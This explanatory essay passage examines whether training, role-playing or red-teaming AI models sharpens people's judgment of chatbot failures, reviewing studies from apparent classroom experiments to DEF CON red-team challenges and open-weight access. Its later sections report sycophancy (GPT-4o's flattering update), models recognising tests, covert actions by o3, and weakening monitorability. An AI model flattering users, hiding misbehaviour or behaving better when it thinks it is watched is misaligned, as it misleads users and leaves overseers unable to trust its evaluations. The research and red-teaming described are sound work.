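A variation on the first step, training a model to be warmer, might surprise learners more. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also made models more sycophantic. The instructions for rewriting the training answers were to use empathy, reassurance and an informal tone, and to preserve every factual detail. A learner could therefore find nothing false in a set of training examples and still end up with a less reliable model.

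### What the exercise leaves out

The learner starts the exercise knowing which copy has the fault, what the fault is and which claims are false, while someone talking to an unfamiliar chatbot knows none of this and usually has no unchanged copy to compare it with. A model that agrees with 80% of false claims also makes the fault look easier to spot than it was for Bo and colleagues' students.

Fine-tuning a model to flatter people also doesn't teach the person doing it about other subjects, such as tax law, where the model may make mistakes. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students most often caught hallucinations about coding and other technical topics, which they knew well. People who lacked knowledge of the subject tended to miss subtler faults, such as flawed reasoning. Similarly, in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst and Peng, 2025),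 17 teenagers looked for problems in image generators and search tools, and their contributions depended on their hobbies, their identities and the trends they followed.

The exercise could still teach learners to stop treating a chatbot's agreement as evidence, and to present their own ideas as somebody else's when they ask for feedback. But they can learn this without changing any weights, since a system prompt that tells a model to agree with everything would produce much the same contrast in a minute. Fine-tuning also shows them that a model can flatter users without being instructed to, so a harmless-looking system prompt doesn't guarantee a neutral model.

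With a few changes, the exercise could also test whether the learner has become better at spotting sycophancy. A partner would hide the labels, add a model the learner had never used, and make the flattery less obvious by mixing the agreeable training examples with many ordinary ones. The learner would then read single answers and flag the sycophantic ones. Comparing learners' d′ with that of people who had only tried the system prompt would show whether altering the weights was worth the extra effort.

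### Reading a model's weights

A learner who opened the files of both copies would find a very large number of weights, many of them slightly different, and nothing to show which ones make a model agree too much. A simpler model avoids this problem. A linear regression, for instance, multiplies each fact about an apartment by a weight and adds up the results to estimate its price, so anyone can see what each weight does.

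*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing such weights helps people catch a model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. In the first, 1,250 people practised on 10 New York apartments, learning the real price after each one, and then estimated the prices of 12 more. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some of these people could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The rest had no model.

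The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there were. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments. The last apartment in the test, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high.

People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting what it would estimate. But whether the model used two facts or eight, people who could see its weights corrected the mistake on the last apartment less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups' corrections didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

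People seem to have been worse at telling when a visible model was wrong, rather than more trusting of visible models in general. They were too slow to depart from a visible model when it was wrong, but on ordinary apartments they didn't follow the visible two-fact model significantly more closely than the hidden eight-fact one.

The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, seeing the weights was almost no disadvantage for participants who also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Forming an opinion before reading a chatbot's answer might help for the same reason.

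These participants could see the weights but couldn't change them. Someone who halved the bathroom weight and saw the predicted prices fall might have realised that the model overvalued bathrooms. The experiments therefore count against the idea that people will notice a model's mistakes just because they can see how it works, but they don't rule out a benefit from altering weights.

### Learning from one's own data

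People might pay more attention to how a model works if it makes predictions about them. Register (2024), in *The Future of AI Can Be Kind*, reprints a 2020 experiment with Amy Ko that tested this idea on 51 university students who had never studied machine learning. They learned about linear regression in one of three ways:

- Twenty students entered their own grades in five courses, along with how interested they had been in each. An interactive lesson then fitted a line to these points. The students guessed where the line should go, saw how far off they were, and watched the software improve the line step by step.
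- Seventeen students did the same interactive lesson with data about an imaginary student.
- Fourteen students read a printed list of facts about linear regression.

All the students then criticised two imaginary models. One predicted students' grades from their interest in a course, so that the instructor could offer extra help. The other set a family's financial aid by its number of children. The students also wrote letters arguing against each model's decision. Without knowing which lesson each student had taken, Register and Ko counted the relevant ideas the student raised, such as outliers, missing factors or a poor fit to the data.

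| | Own data | Imaginary student's data | Printed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned how well the model performed | 70% | 41% | 35% |

Students who had used their own data based their letters on significantly more of these ideas than the other students did. Those who had used an imaginary student's data did no better in this respect than those who had read the list. Both interactive groups did the same activities, so guessing lines and watching the software correct them apparently helped students write better-grounded letters only when the data were their own.

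It is unclear why the students' own data helped. Register and Ko expected these students to connect the ideas to their own lives, but the students mentioned personal experiences no more often than the others did. They knew their own grades, so they may have noticed more easily when a line fitted to five points described those grades badly. Their data were also messier than those of the imaginary student, whose grades rose neatly with interest.

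The experiment measured whether students criticized models, not whether they could detect failures. The instructions told students that the models had made wrong predictions, so they didn't have to discover this, and there was no sound model they could wrongly reject. Students also got credit for raising an idea whether or not they gave reasons for it. For example, "I don't think your model for predicting exam grades is accurate" counted as a comment on performance, so a student who had learned to complain about every model could have scored very well.

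In a later study from the same dissertation, students considered AI errors more urgent when they could relate to them. A lesson built on students' own data may therefore engage them without making them more alert to errors that affect other people.

### Children who train their own models

Children often begin with Google's Teachable Machine, a website where they train a model to sort images. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), children chose the training images, then swapped models and tested each other's. Training such a classifier is what Hogarth calls a "kind" learning environment, because a child who holds up a banana and gets the label "apple" knows at once that the model is wrong. Swapping models should expose more errors, since a classmate will probably try objects or backgrounds that the maker didn't think of.

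Children can also anticipate failures in machines they design. *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024) describes storyboards that children made for machines they would like to teach. One child, called Kevin in the paper, realised that a device meant to call the emergency services on hearing the word "alarm" might also call them when a friend merely mentioned an alarm. Most of the children who chose to train their machines would have fixed errors by adding more examples. Another child, Brian, expected the machine to make no mistakes because "it knows everything".

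Adding training examples is a sensible way to fix an image classifier, but only the model's maker can do it. A child who asks a commercial chatbot about the Romans can only check its answers.

A few researchers have moved on to language models. *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long workshop where 16 teenagers aged 14 and 15 made very small language models that produced text such as recipes, film scripts and song lyrics. The teenagers collected the training text and chose how long to train each model and how random its output should be. The researchers trained the models overnight because the computers at the science centre weren't powerful enough. The next day, the teenagers examined the output, changed the training text and sent it back for another round of training.

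This comes closer to real model training than anything else here, and it let the teenagers see how changes to the text and settings affected the results. But the models were tiny, so their failures were absurd. One recipe repeatedly listed "teaspoon salt" and included the instruction "mix well with lavender". Someone who learned about errors mainly from such models might expect a chatbot's errors to look like nonsense too.

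One teenager built a generator of animal facts, which could have been a good way to study hallucination. After the first round, they removed all the references and symbols from the training text. That probably made the output tidier, but there is no obvious reason it would have made the facts more accurate. A teacher could then have asked the class to look up ten of the model's facts, count the false ones and check whether the tidier version had fewer.

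Morales-Navarro and colleagues identified ten ideas about technology and ten about ethics and society that the teenagers expressed while working. They wanted to find the range of ideas, so they didn't count how common each was. The workshop had no comparison group and didn't test whether the teenagers could spot false output. It provides evidence about how young people reason about models they are building, but not about whether they can judge a chatbot somebody else built.

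### Playing the part of a model

The most relevant randomised trial replaces training with role play. *Train Yourself as an LLM* tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model going through three stages of training:

1. In pretraining, the player predicts the next word of a text from a short list of options.
2. In fine-tuning, the player answers questions by imitating sample answers.
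3. In training on human feedback, the player compares two acceptable answers and picks the one that a scoring system would prefer.

A wrong choice raises the player's loss or lowers their reward, and each question ends with a short explanation, such as what a hallucination is. The player chooses only from options the researchers wrote and never handles a real model's weights.

In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned American adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means, without offering a cause. The third helped people choose among five hotels and promoted certain ones as "Featured". The analysis covered 274 people.

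| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Manipulative request for money | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Hotel recommendation | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

The researchers report that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58, p = .045), which is not the same as 42% fewer people being persuaded. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, and they were 1.46 after the video and 0.93 after LLMimic. The ratio of these is 0.64, or 0.58 after adjusting for education, experience with AI and a few other differences between people. The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points. Part of that drop arose because more of the LLMimic group happened to get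 the manipulative chatbot, which persuaded the fewest people. With the same mix of chatbots in both groups, the drop would have been about 9 points.

The evidence for an effect is also fragile. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true reduction in odds could be from 4% to 65%. An unadjusted comparison of the two overall percentages gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. The effect was not significant for any of the three chatbots on its own, though each group was small. The largest difference came from the hotels, where being "persuaded" meant choosing a promoted hotel that may have been a good choice.

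### Resistance without better judgment

With LLMimic, the share of people who gave in fell by about 6 points for the manipulative chatbot and 7 for the charity appeal. If LLMimic had improved people's judgment, it should have helped them resist the chatbot more than the charity appeal.

To put this in terms of d′, count each refusal as a flag and treat the manipulative request as the one that people should refuse. These are rough calculations from the group totals:

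| | Refused the manipulative request | Refused the charity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the video | 67.6% | 24.1% | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| After LLMimic | 73.8% | 30.8% | 1.14 | −0.07 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, while response bias moved toward refusing. This resembles the "more suspicion only" prediction from the theories of learning, although the groups are too small to rule out a modest gain in d′, and declining to give to charity isn't a mistake in the way that rejecting a true answer is. The researchers acknowledge that LLMimic seems to have built a general resistance that doesn't separate manipulative requests from legitimate ones.

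The researchers also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played LLMimic gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, compared with $62.54) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43.18, compared with $60.82). But only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants were also told that the situations were simulated and asked to behave as if they were real, and people may be far more generous with imaginary money.

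The other sign of discernment is that people rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful after LLMimic (6.17 out of 7, compared with 5.31). However, the rating question asked whether people felt they had enough information to make a decision. People can feel well informed by a misleading chatbot, so the rating doesn't show that they judged its honesty correctly.

### What might explain the resistance

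LLMimic raised people's average self-rated AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. Of the ten statements they rated, the biggest gain was on being able to explain how AI learns from data, which the game had just taught. There was no significant gain on the statement closest to spotting manipulation, which was about realising when AI influences one's decisions.

People with higher self-rated literacy were also no less likely to be persuaded once the analysis accounted for which lesson they had taken. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it didn't explain the result either.

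The lesson's content offers a simpler explanation. LLMimic included examples of manipulative language, had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details. The history video wasn't designed to teach any of this. People may have resisted because they had just learned that chatbots persuade, and the role play might have added little. Orchinik and Rand's short warning against political persuasion suggests that information alone can have a considerable effect. To isolate the effect of the role play, the researchers would have to give the control group the same material on persuasion as a text or video. They accept that they need a more closely matched control group.

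Another concern is that 195 of the 469 people who began the study didn't finish, failed an attention check or talked to the chatbot for too long. The two groups that remained were similar in education, trust in AI and experience with it. But an interactive game and a video may put off different kinds of people, and patience or attentiveness could affect how someone responds to a persistent chatbot. The conversation also came shortly after the lesson, and the researchers didn't test anyone again later.

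In the trial, neither how often people already used AI nor how expert they considered themselves significantly predicted whether a chatbot persuaded them. People who spent more of their working lives on negotiation, marketing or sales were more likely to give in, although active inoculation is supposed to work by giving people practice at persuading others.

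## Open access and failures found by the public

If even one user in a hundred thousand notices a fault in an AI model and tells the others, they can all benefit, including those who have never tinkered with a model. This is one argument for open-weight models. Even if tinkering does little for the average person's judgment, letting more people examine a model might reveal more of its failures.

### From access to correction

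Open access to a model leads to fixes only if enough people probe it and some of them notice a real failure and report it. Somebody must then verify the report, and somebody with control over the model must act on it.

Large numbers help most with noticing. Suppose each user has a probability p of noticing and reporting a particular fault, and n users do so independently. The probability of at least one report is:

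1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing and reporting a fault, a million users will almost certainly produce at least one report (99.995%), but an event with 2,000 testers has only about a 2% chance of producing one. The testers would need to be hundreds of times better at noticing the fault to match the users of a popular product.

But more users also send more mistaken reports. If one user in 1,000 complains about a fault that doesn't exist, a million users will send about 1,000 false reports along with 10 true ones. Somebody then has to find the 1% that are right. Having more users doesn't help at all if p is zero, for example when a chatbot leaves out a fact that none of its users know.

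### Users who tested Twitter's cropping

Before chatbots became popular, people had found faults in other algorithms by using them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system and using the output to infer how it works and what harm it might do. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which ordinary use of a system, such as a search engine or translation tool, led people to discover or investigate harmful behaviour.

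In September 2020, a researcher named Madland tweeted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on a video call. Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed only him.

Another user put the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the reason might be McConnell's red tie, since Obama's was blue, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People then varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

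Much of this tinkering was good. People proposed other explanations and changed one thing at a time to test them. They also found something Twitter had missed, although the company said it had tested the software for bias. But people may have been more likely to post striking results than dull ones, so nobody could tell from the posts how often the software favoured lighter skin.

Shen and colleagues studied four of the cases closely:

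| Suspected fault | Who took part | Did users prove it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter crops out darker-skinned people | Thousands of users, building on each other's tests | They collected examples but didn't measure how common it was | Press coverage, and a promise to rely less on automatic cropping |
| Twitter crops out women's heads | A handful of users at first | No, they did little testing | Almost nothing |
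| Yelp hides good reviews of businesses that won't buy advertising | Many business owners, on Yelp's own forum | No | Wide publicity and nearly 700 lawsuits, which failed |
| Booking.com won't give a hotel less than 2.5 out of 10 | Many guests, with no easy way to talk to each other | Yes | Little publicity, though the company later lowered the minimum to 1 |

The attention a complaint received didn't depend on whether it had been proven. The Yelp complaint received far more than the Booking.com one, perhaps because the owners' livelihoods were at stake and they could organise on a forum. The two Twitter complaints concerned the same software, but only the one about race spread widely. Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but consider the question open.

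The Booking.com fault was also much easier to verify. A guest who chose the lowest rating for everything could see that a score of 2.5 was too high. Business owners on Yelp only saw reviews disappear, which could have happened for other reasons, such as the reviewers' profiles looking fake.

Users can contribute knowledge that a company's staff lack. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender biases from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", an error that people familiar with these buildings can spot without understanding algorithms.

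However, the people who started these audits were often not typical users. In 9 of the 15 cases, Shen and colleagues describe them as researchers, programmers, engineers or technology entrepreneurs. The same selection problem affects comparisons of frequent and occasional users. Shen and colleagues also began with well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more. Their collection leaves out faults that nobody noticed and complaints that nobody took up, so it can't show how often public auditing succeeds.

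### Public testing at DEF CON

In August 2023, leading AI companies opened their language models to public testing at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls it the first event of its kind. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with eight models, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. They could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make a mathematical mistake or describe an imaginary mountain range as real. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions (42%).

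Most of the failures people thought they had found therefore didn't count. Some participants may have taken a correct answer for a wrong one, and others may have found a real mistake that didn't meet the challenge's conditions. The data don't include failures that people saw but didn't recognise, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate or d′.

The table combines the organisers' count of conversations with the acceptance rates in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

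| What participants tried to get from the model | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical mistake | 1,668 | 76% |
| A made-up place presented as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| A false statement about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Inconsistent treatment of minority and majority groups | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 773 | 24% |
| A defence of human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

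These rates reflect how easily the chatbots failed, as ITPro Today assumes, but also how well participants could tell that they had succeeded. Anyone can check a sum on a calculator, but people may disagree about whether a paragraph excuses child labour. The models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

People had 2,350 conversations trying to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, but only 275 trying to get it to give false information about citizens' rights. Their effort didn't match how much harm each failure could do. They were competing for points and prizes, and extracting a secret number makes a better game. A company that relied on volunteers might learn much more about failures that are fun to look for than about dull ones.

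The most useful finding for ordinary users was that a chatbot could accept a false premise in a question. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a major producer. The organisers' summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that a chatbot might also agree with a user who sounded like an authority, even when the user was wrong. People who share their opinions in normal conversation could therefore get a false answer without trying to.

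The event measured what participants found, not whether they became better at judging chatbots. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public participation as a way to make people more aware of how AI can fail. That awareness could be valuable, but it might just make people more suspicious, as apparently happened with the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits.

At the next year's event, one strange answer was no longer enough evidence. Participants tested a single model, OLMo, and had to show that it departed significantly from its published description. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they also had to prove that a prompt was statistically likely to produce the bad output.

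According to *A Case Study Informing LLM Flaw Reporting Practices* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of $10,000 in prize money. That is 0.4 reports per person, down from 2.8 submissions per person the year before. Raising the standard probably filtered out many accidents, but judges still had to evaluate every report by hand, and CSET says they worked nonstop all weekend. If 200 careful reports take that much work, a company with hundreds of millions of users can't treat every complaint the same way.

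### The update that flattered its users

The best-known chatbot failure found through public use is probably GPT-4o's flattery of users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures, including whether they are correct and whether users like them. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

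Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly "off".
- It had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

OpenAI released the update, which reached all users on Friday, April 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

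This was fast, and it didn't depend on open weights. People outside OpenAI could only chat with the model, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It's less clear how much credit the public deserves, because OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend but doesn't separate public complaints from what its staff noticed.

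Users had also helped cause the problem. Their thumbs-up ratings probably rewarded agreeable answers, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. This is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people more often choose an affirming chatbot over a neutral or challenging one. Averaging millions of ratings can hide flattery because most people enjoy it, but a few people who describe a problem clearly can reveal it even if everyone else is happy.

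The expert testers matter most to the question of whether tinkering builds judgment, because they spend a lot of time with each new model before its release and so have far more hands-on practice than almost anyone. Some of them sensed that something was wrong, but they worried more about the model's tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Their experience seems to have given them only a vague suspicion, which is easy to overrule when the metrics look good.

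OpenAI has since promised to take such impressions more seriously, test for sycophancy, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour. That may be right, but one correct hunch doesn't show that the testers' hunches are reliable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and to judge the testers' skill, one would need to know how often they had also felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

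The public could notice the flattery but not explain it, because only OpenAI knew which scores it had used in training. Even publishing the model's weights wouldn't have revealed those scores. The developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account that followed (Willison, 2025).

### What weights add to chat access

OpenAI soon withdrew the April version of GPT-4o, so people could no longer investigate it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a log of changes and a way to postpone or decline updates. Open weights provide something close to this. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so researchers can repeat a test a year later, and others can check the result on an identical copy.

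People with access to a model's weights can also fine-tune it without the developer's permission. Researchers found through fine-tuning that training models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic, which nobody could have discovered just by chatting with a finished model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, but can limit or end that service at any time.

The third advantage is being able to see the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can record these numbers for two kinds of prompt and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe also works on new prompts, the numbers must contain information about the difference.

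*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied this method to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. This is a problem for anyone who tests models, because a model that can detect a test might behave better during it than in real use. Users may find no trace of this ability in the model's ordinary answers.

A working probe doesn't show that a model acts on the information, though. Test prompts often look artificial, and a model could register that without changing its behaviour. To show a change in behaviour, researchers need a further experiment that alters what the model appears to believe about its situation.

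Even with the weights, people may not be able to tell where a fault came from. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo, the model used at the second DEF CON event. Most well-known open models aren't open source in this sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

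### Who examines open models

There seems to be no reliable count of the people who run or modify open-weight models, or of how many of them look for failures. Download figures wouldn't provide either count, because one person may download a model many times, a company may download it once for thousands of employees, and most people who download a model presumably want to use it rather than audit it.

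People who are allowed to download an open model may still be unable to examine it, because the best ones are difficult to run. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open model, has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even at one byte per weight, it would need about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. People can rent access to such a model or run a smaller one.

Organised testing attracts very few people compared with the number who use chatbots such as ChatGPT. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people from nine countries took part in a Singapore event in late 2024, which tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The following edition tested for leaks of private data and had just over 80 participants from 14 countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).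 The smaller number doesn't show that interest fell, because the organisers may have limited the places.

Supporters of openness could reply that a few people are enough to find failures, since one group can publish a finding about Llama and everyone who uses the model can benefit. This is a good argument for openness as a way to find failures, but a weaker one for openness as a way to teach more people to spot them, because users learn only about the failure that the specialists found. No trial has yet tested whether fine-tuning a model teaches people to catch other failures.

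Openness may do more for people whom large companies serve badly. In his introduction to Mozilla's report, Raffi Krikorian, its chief technology officer, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves. He says these people own their tools and didn't have to ask permission. They are also well placed to notice mistakes. A fluent Māori speaker will hear a wrong word that a tester in California would miss, and the broadcaster can correct its own model without waiting for a company to do it.

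People who find a fault in an open-weight model can more easily fix it themselves, but correcting their copy doesn't correct the others. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it, so a fault is harder to fix everywhere than in a model the developer hosts. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, for example, everyone who used it in ChatGPT got the repaired version within about a day.

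### Misuse and structured access

The main objection to open weights is that they are as useful to people who want to do harm as to people who want to prevent it. A person who can fine-tune a model to study its flattery can also fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A company can close the account of somebody who misuses its chatbot, but it can't take back weights people have already downloaded.

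The possible harm grows as open models become more capable. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The result concerns the model's capabilities, not how easily someone can remove its safeguards, but it shows why removable safeguards are a serious weakness.

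Structured access is a proposed compromise in which the company keeps the weights but lets selected outsiders fine-tune the model, read its full reasoning or record its internal activity under agreed conditions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a company's own evaluators unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. It suggests using protected, isolated systems for the most sensitive work. Apollo Research tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from this policy, but it also has experience of what chat access can't reveal.

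In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often the model took covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that it concealed).

| Change to the model's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed thoughts about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Added thoughts about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

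The model behaved worse when its reasoning didn't mention a test than when it did. A probe alone can't replace this experiment, which required editing the model's reasoning. Ordinary users can't do that, but the experiment didn't require OpenAI to publish the weights. Structured access can therefore let researchers find at least some failures that they couldn't find through chat, without giving everyone the same access.

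The weakness of structured access is that companies decide who gets in. Apollo Research describes the current arrangements as voluntary, so a company could turn away the evaluators it finds most troublesome. Also, only a few organisations do the work. Structured access might make AI safer for everyone, but it would do almost nothing to help the public judge a chatbot's answers for themselves.

The two approaches can coexist, since people can practise on older or smaller open models while selected researchers examine the most dangerous ones. A teenager who fine-tunes a small model to write recipes poses little risk. The disagreement is mostly about the strongest models, where the need for outside scrutiny and the possible harm from misuse are both greatest.

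### Behind the frontier

Open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones, so people who study them are usually studying abilities that closed models had some months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on December 3, 2026, with an index that combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

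Other measures give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

A delay of a few months matters a lot if a failure first appears in the most capable models. GPT-4o's flattery lasted only a few days, so a researcher who had waited for an equally capable open model would have missed it. The delay matters less for older problems, such as invented citations. But an open model may still fail in different ways from a closed one with the same score, because its developer trained it differently.

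### Models that recognise tests

Tinkering also becomes less informative if models can detect when someone is testing them. According to Apollo Research, several recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

Models don't always write such thoughts down. Apollo Research also reports that Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model and found explicit mentions of being in a test 0.8% of the time, but internal signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Someone reading only the model's text would have missed most of these cases. This matters for safety because monitoring an AI agent typically means having another model review its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests of models, that several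 properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Anthropic's checks on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, suggest that awareness of being tested affects what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong, reports that internal activity linked this awareness to a particular choice in 43% of the conversations from an automated audit. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Outsiders can't easily measure this themselves, because they would need access to the model's internal activity.

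Forum users who pitch deliberately bad business ideas to a chatbot could run into the same problem. If the model recognises the pitch as a test, it might criticise the idea but praise an equally bad plan from someone who is serious. No study here has measured how often this happens in casual probing, which may look quite different from a laboratory's evaluations. Still, tinkerers would do well to test models on their own real work as well as on invented examples.

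Researchers with deeper access can also suppress a model's internal activity related to tests. Anthropic did this in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research reports that some kinds of misbehaviour then increased. People with the skill and the computers can attempt this on an open-weight model, but for a closed model they depend on the company to do it and publish the result.
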